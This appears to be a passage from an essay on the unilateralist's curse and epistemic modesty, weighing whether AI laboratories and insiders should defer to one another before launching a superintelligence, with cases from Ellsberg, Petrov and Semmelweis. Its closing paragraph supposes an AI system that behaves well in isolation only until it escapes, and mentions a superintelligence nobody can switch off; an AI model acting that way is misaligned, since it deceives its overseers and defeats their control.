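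Armstrong answers the historical test by arguing that theory matters more where experience is less useful. The theory is untested, and its exact percentages could well be wrong, but the model's central claim needs much weaker assumptions. If several people can each start something, and each may mistakenly think it good for their own reasons, adding more people makes a mistaken start more likely.

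### Who gains from conformity

Bostrom and colleagues also worry in the working paper that the principle may strengthen groups that are already powerful. In their example, mafia bosses would hold their cartel together by deferring to one another. The principle applies only to people acting for the common good, but powerful people often believe they are, and they add in a note that the bosses might believe this too.

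Ellsberg's case shows how this could happen in an office. The people with access to a secret often have the most reason to keep it. If each of them defers to the majority of the others, the secret is kept and the public never learns there was an issue to vote on.

Employees of an AI company could face the same choice. An engineer might find evidence that a system is unsafe, while most of the colleagues who have seen it want to launch anyway. Deferring to them would keep the evidence from everyone else who might object. The curse still applies to leaks, since any one person can make one. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the more journalists have a sensitive story, the more likely someone is to publish it, even if publication does more harm than good. But leaked test results that show a danger help rivals and governments judge a launch, whereas leaked model weights would give more people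 the power to launch the system.

The worry about power therefore applies most strongly to a rule that keeps insiders silent. It does not support a launch, because a laboratory that launches alone takes a decision away from everybody else, whereas Ellsberg gave the public information it could act on.

### Whether to defer in belief as well

The advice so far has been to defer in action. Some people think that a person who disagrees with equally competent judges should also change their mind. Gregory Lewis defends a strong version of this view in his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that on nearly every question, your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally well-placed judge.

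Lewis gives the example of Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges and have shared all their evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80 per cent sure that it is, and Beatrice 40 per cent. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60 per cent, since there is no reason to trust one more than the other. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because being Adam is not evidence that Adam is right.

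Averaging estimates of the risk of a launch would raise some people's estimates and lower others'. Suppose a laboratory puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent and four equally competent rivals put it at 10, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. The average is about 16 per cent, so a laboratory that accepts at most 10 per cent would no longer launch. With the same four rival estimates, a critic who was 99 per cent sure of catastrophe would have to come down to about 36 per cent.

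Lewis still wants people to think for themselves. If people report only opinions they have already adjusted toward other people's, others will count the same view twice. He therefore distinguishes how a question looks to you from what you believe after taking everyone else's views into account. You can report the first and act on the second. A researcher can also spend years on a theory that is probably wrong, because the field benefits if somebody tries it.

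He accepts that modesty does worse whenever a maverick is right, but he thinks mavericks are more often wrong. He compares even the best of them to venture capitalists, who do well although most of their bets fail. That record is good enough for investing in start-ups, but far too poor for a launch where a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as a success would be good, because the launcher would then have to be right at least nine times in ten.

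Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which describes how bad incentives can make respected institutions fail and sometimes let an outsider do better than the experts. He also thinks the argument for modesty proves too much. Most people believe in God, so a consistently modest atheist should apparently become a believer. An atheist who refuses is using their own judgement about when to defer, which modesty was meant to rule out.

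Lewis would answer that he defers to good judges and allows for shared sources, rather than counting everyone equally. For example, he puts the probability that God exists at about 10 per cent. But choosing the judges takes judgement too. He gives the example of somebody in the early 1940s asking whether a bomb could be vastly more powerful than any before it. Explosives experts would probably have said no, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes. With superintelligence, it is just as unclear whether to ask the engineers who build the systems, the researchers who study how they fail, or people who know how states behave in a race.

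Yudkowsky does defer to particular people who have earned it. He once spent about two months writing a lesson plan against the advice of a colleague, Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise and learn from the result. The plan failed, and after that, he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. Potential launchers have no such record, because none of them has launched a superintelligence before.

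He also warns against the opposite mistake. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, he writes that sloppy thinkers will always find a way to dismiss physicists as part of a broken academic system, whether or not the system is broken. A lab head who explained away every rival's caution as politics or public relations would be making the same mistake.

Philosophers have also pointed out that modesty is a disputed theory, so a modest person should doubt it. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, illustrates modesty's appeal with a person who does a calculation in a chamber and then learns that the air is short of oxygen. People who lack oxygen reason badly while feeling clear-headed, so the person should become less confident in the answer. To examine the problem, Christensen imagines a student who keeps forming beliefs modestly even after more expert students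 persuade her that this is probably irrational. He argues that her position can be reasonable, though not because she expects her modest beliefs to be more accurate.

The principle of conformity largely avoids this problem because it applies to actions and not to beliefs. Daoust takes a middle position for groups in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, arguing that people may be modest about their own standards of reasoning when they have limited abilities and work together, as jurors do. Laboratories voting on a launch would be in much the same situation.

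### What carries over to a launch

Mavericks are valuable largely because other people copy their successes and drop their failures. Suppose ten people each try something new. One idea works and spreads everywhere, for a gain of 20. The other nine fail locally, for a loss of 1 each. The total is +11, so it was worth letting all ten try. If each failure spread as widely as the success and caused a loss of 20, the total would be −160. Semmelweis and Galileo belong to the first kind of case, where failures stay local. The rabbits that Thomas Austin released in Australia belong to the second, and so does a sovereign superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

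The past is also a biased sample for judging the risk of extinction. If 100 comparable gambles had passed without a catastrophe, a statistician would normally conclude that the risk of each was probably below about 3 per cent. That reasoning fails for extinction, because anyone alive to study history will find that humanity has survived, whether the past risks were small or large.

Petrov and Ellsberg offer some guidance, although neither did anything like launching a superintelligence. Petrov refused to pass on an alarm, and Ellsberg told the public what its government knew. Comparable acts today would be an engineer refusing to start a system or someone warning about a hidden danger. Such acts can be mistaken, and a lone refusal can delay a good launch, but the rest of the group can usually try again later.

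Somebody who wants to launch may still compare their position to that of Semmelweis. Women kept dying while his colleagues doubted him, and Bostrom thinks a well-aligned superintelligence might save people who are dying now. If the launcher is right, people are dying because of the doubters' caution. But Semmelweis could show a falling death rate in one clinic before anyone else had to follow him. A laboratory can run a superintelligence in isolation first, but good behaviour there is weaker evidence, because a system might behave well only until it gets out.
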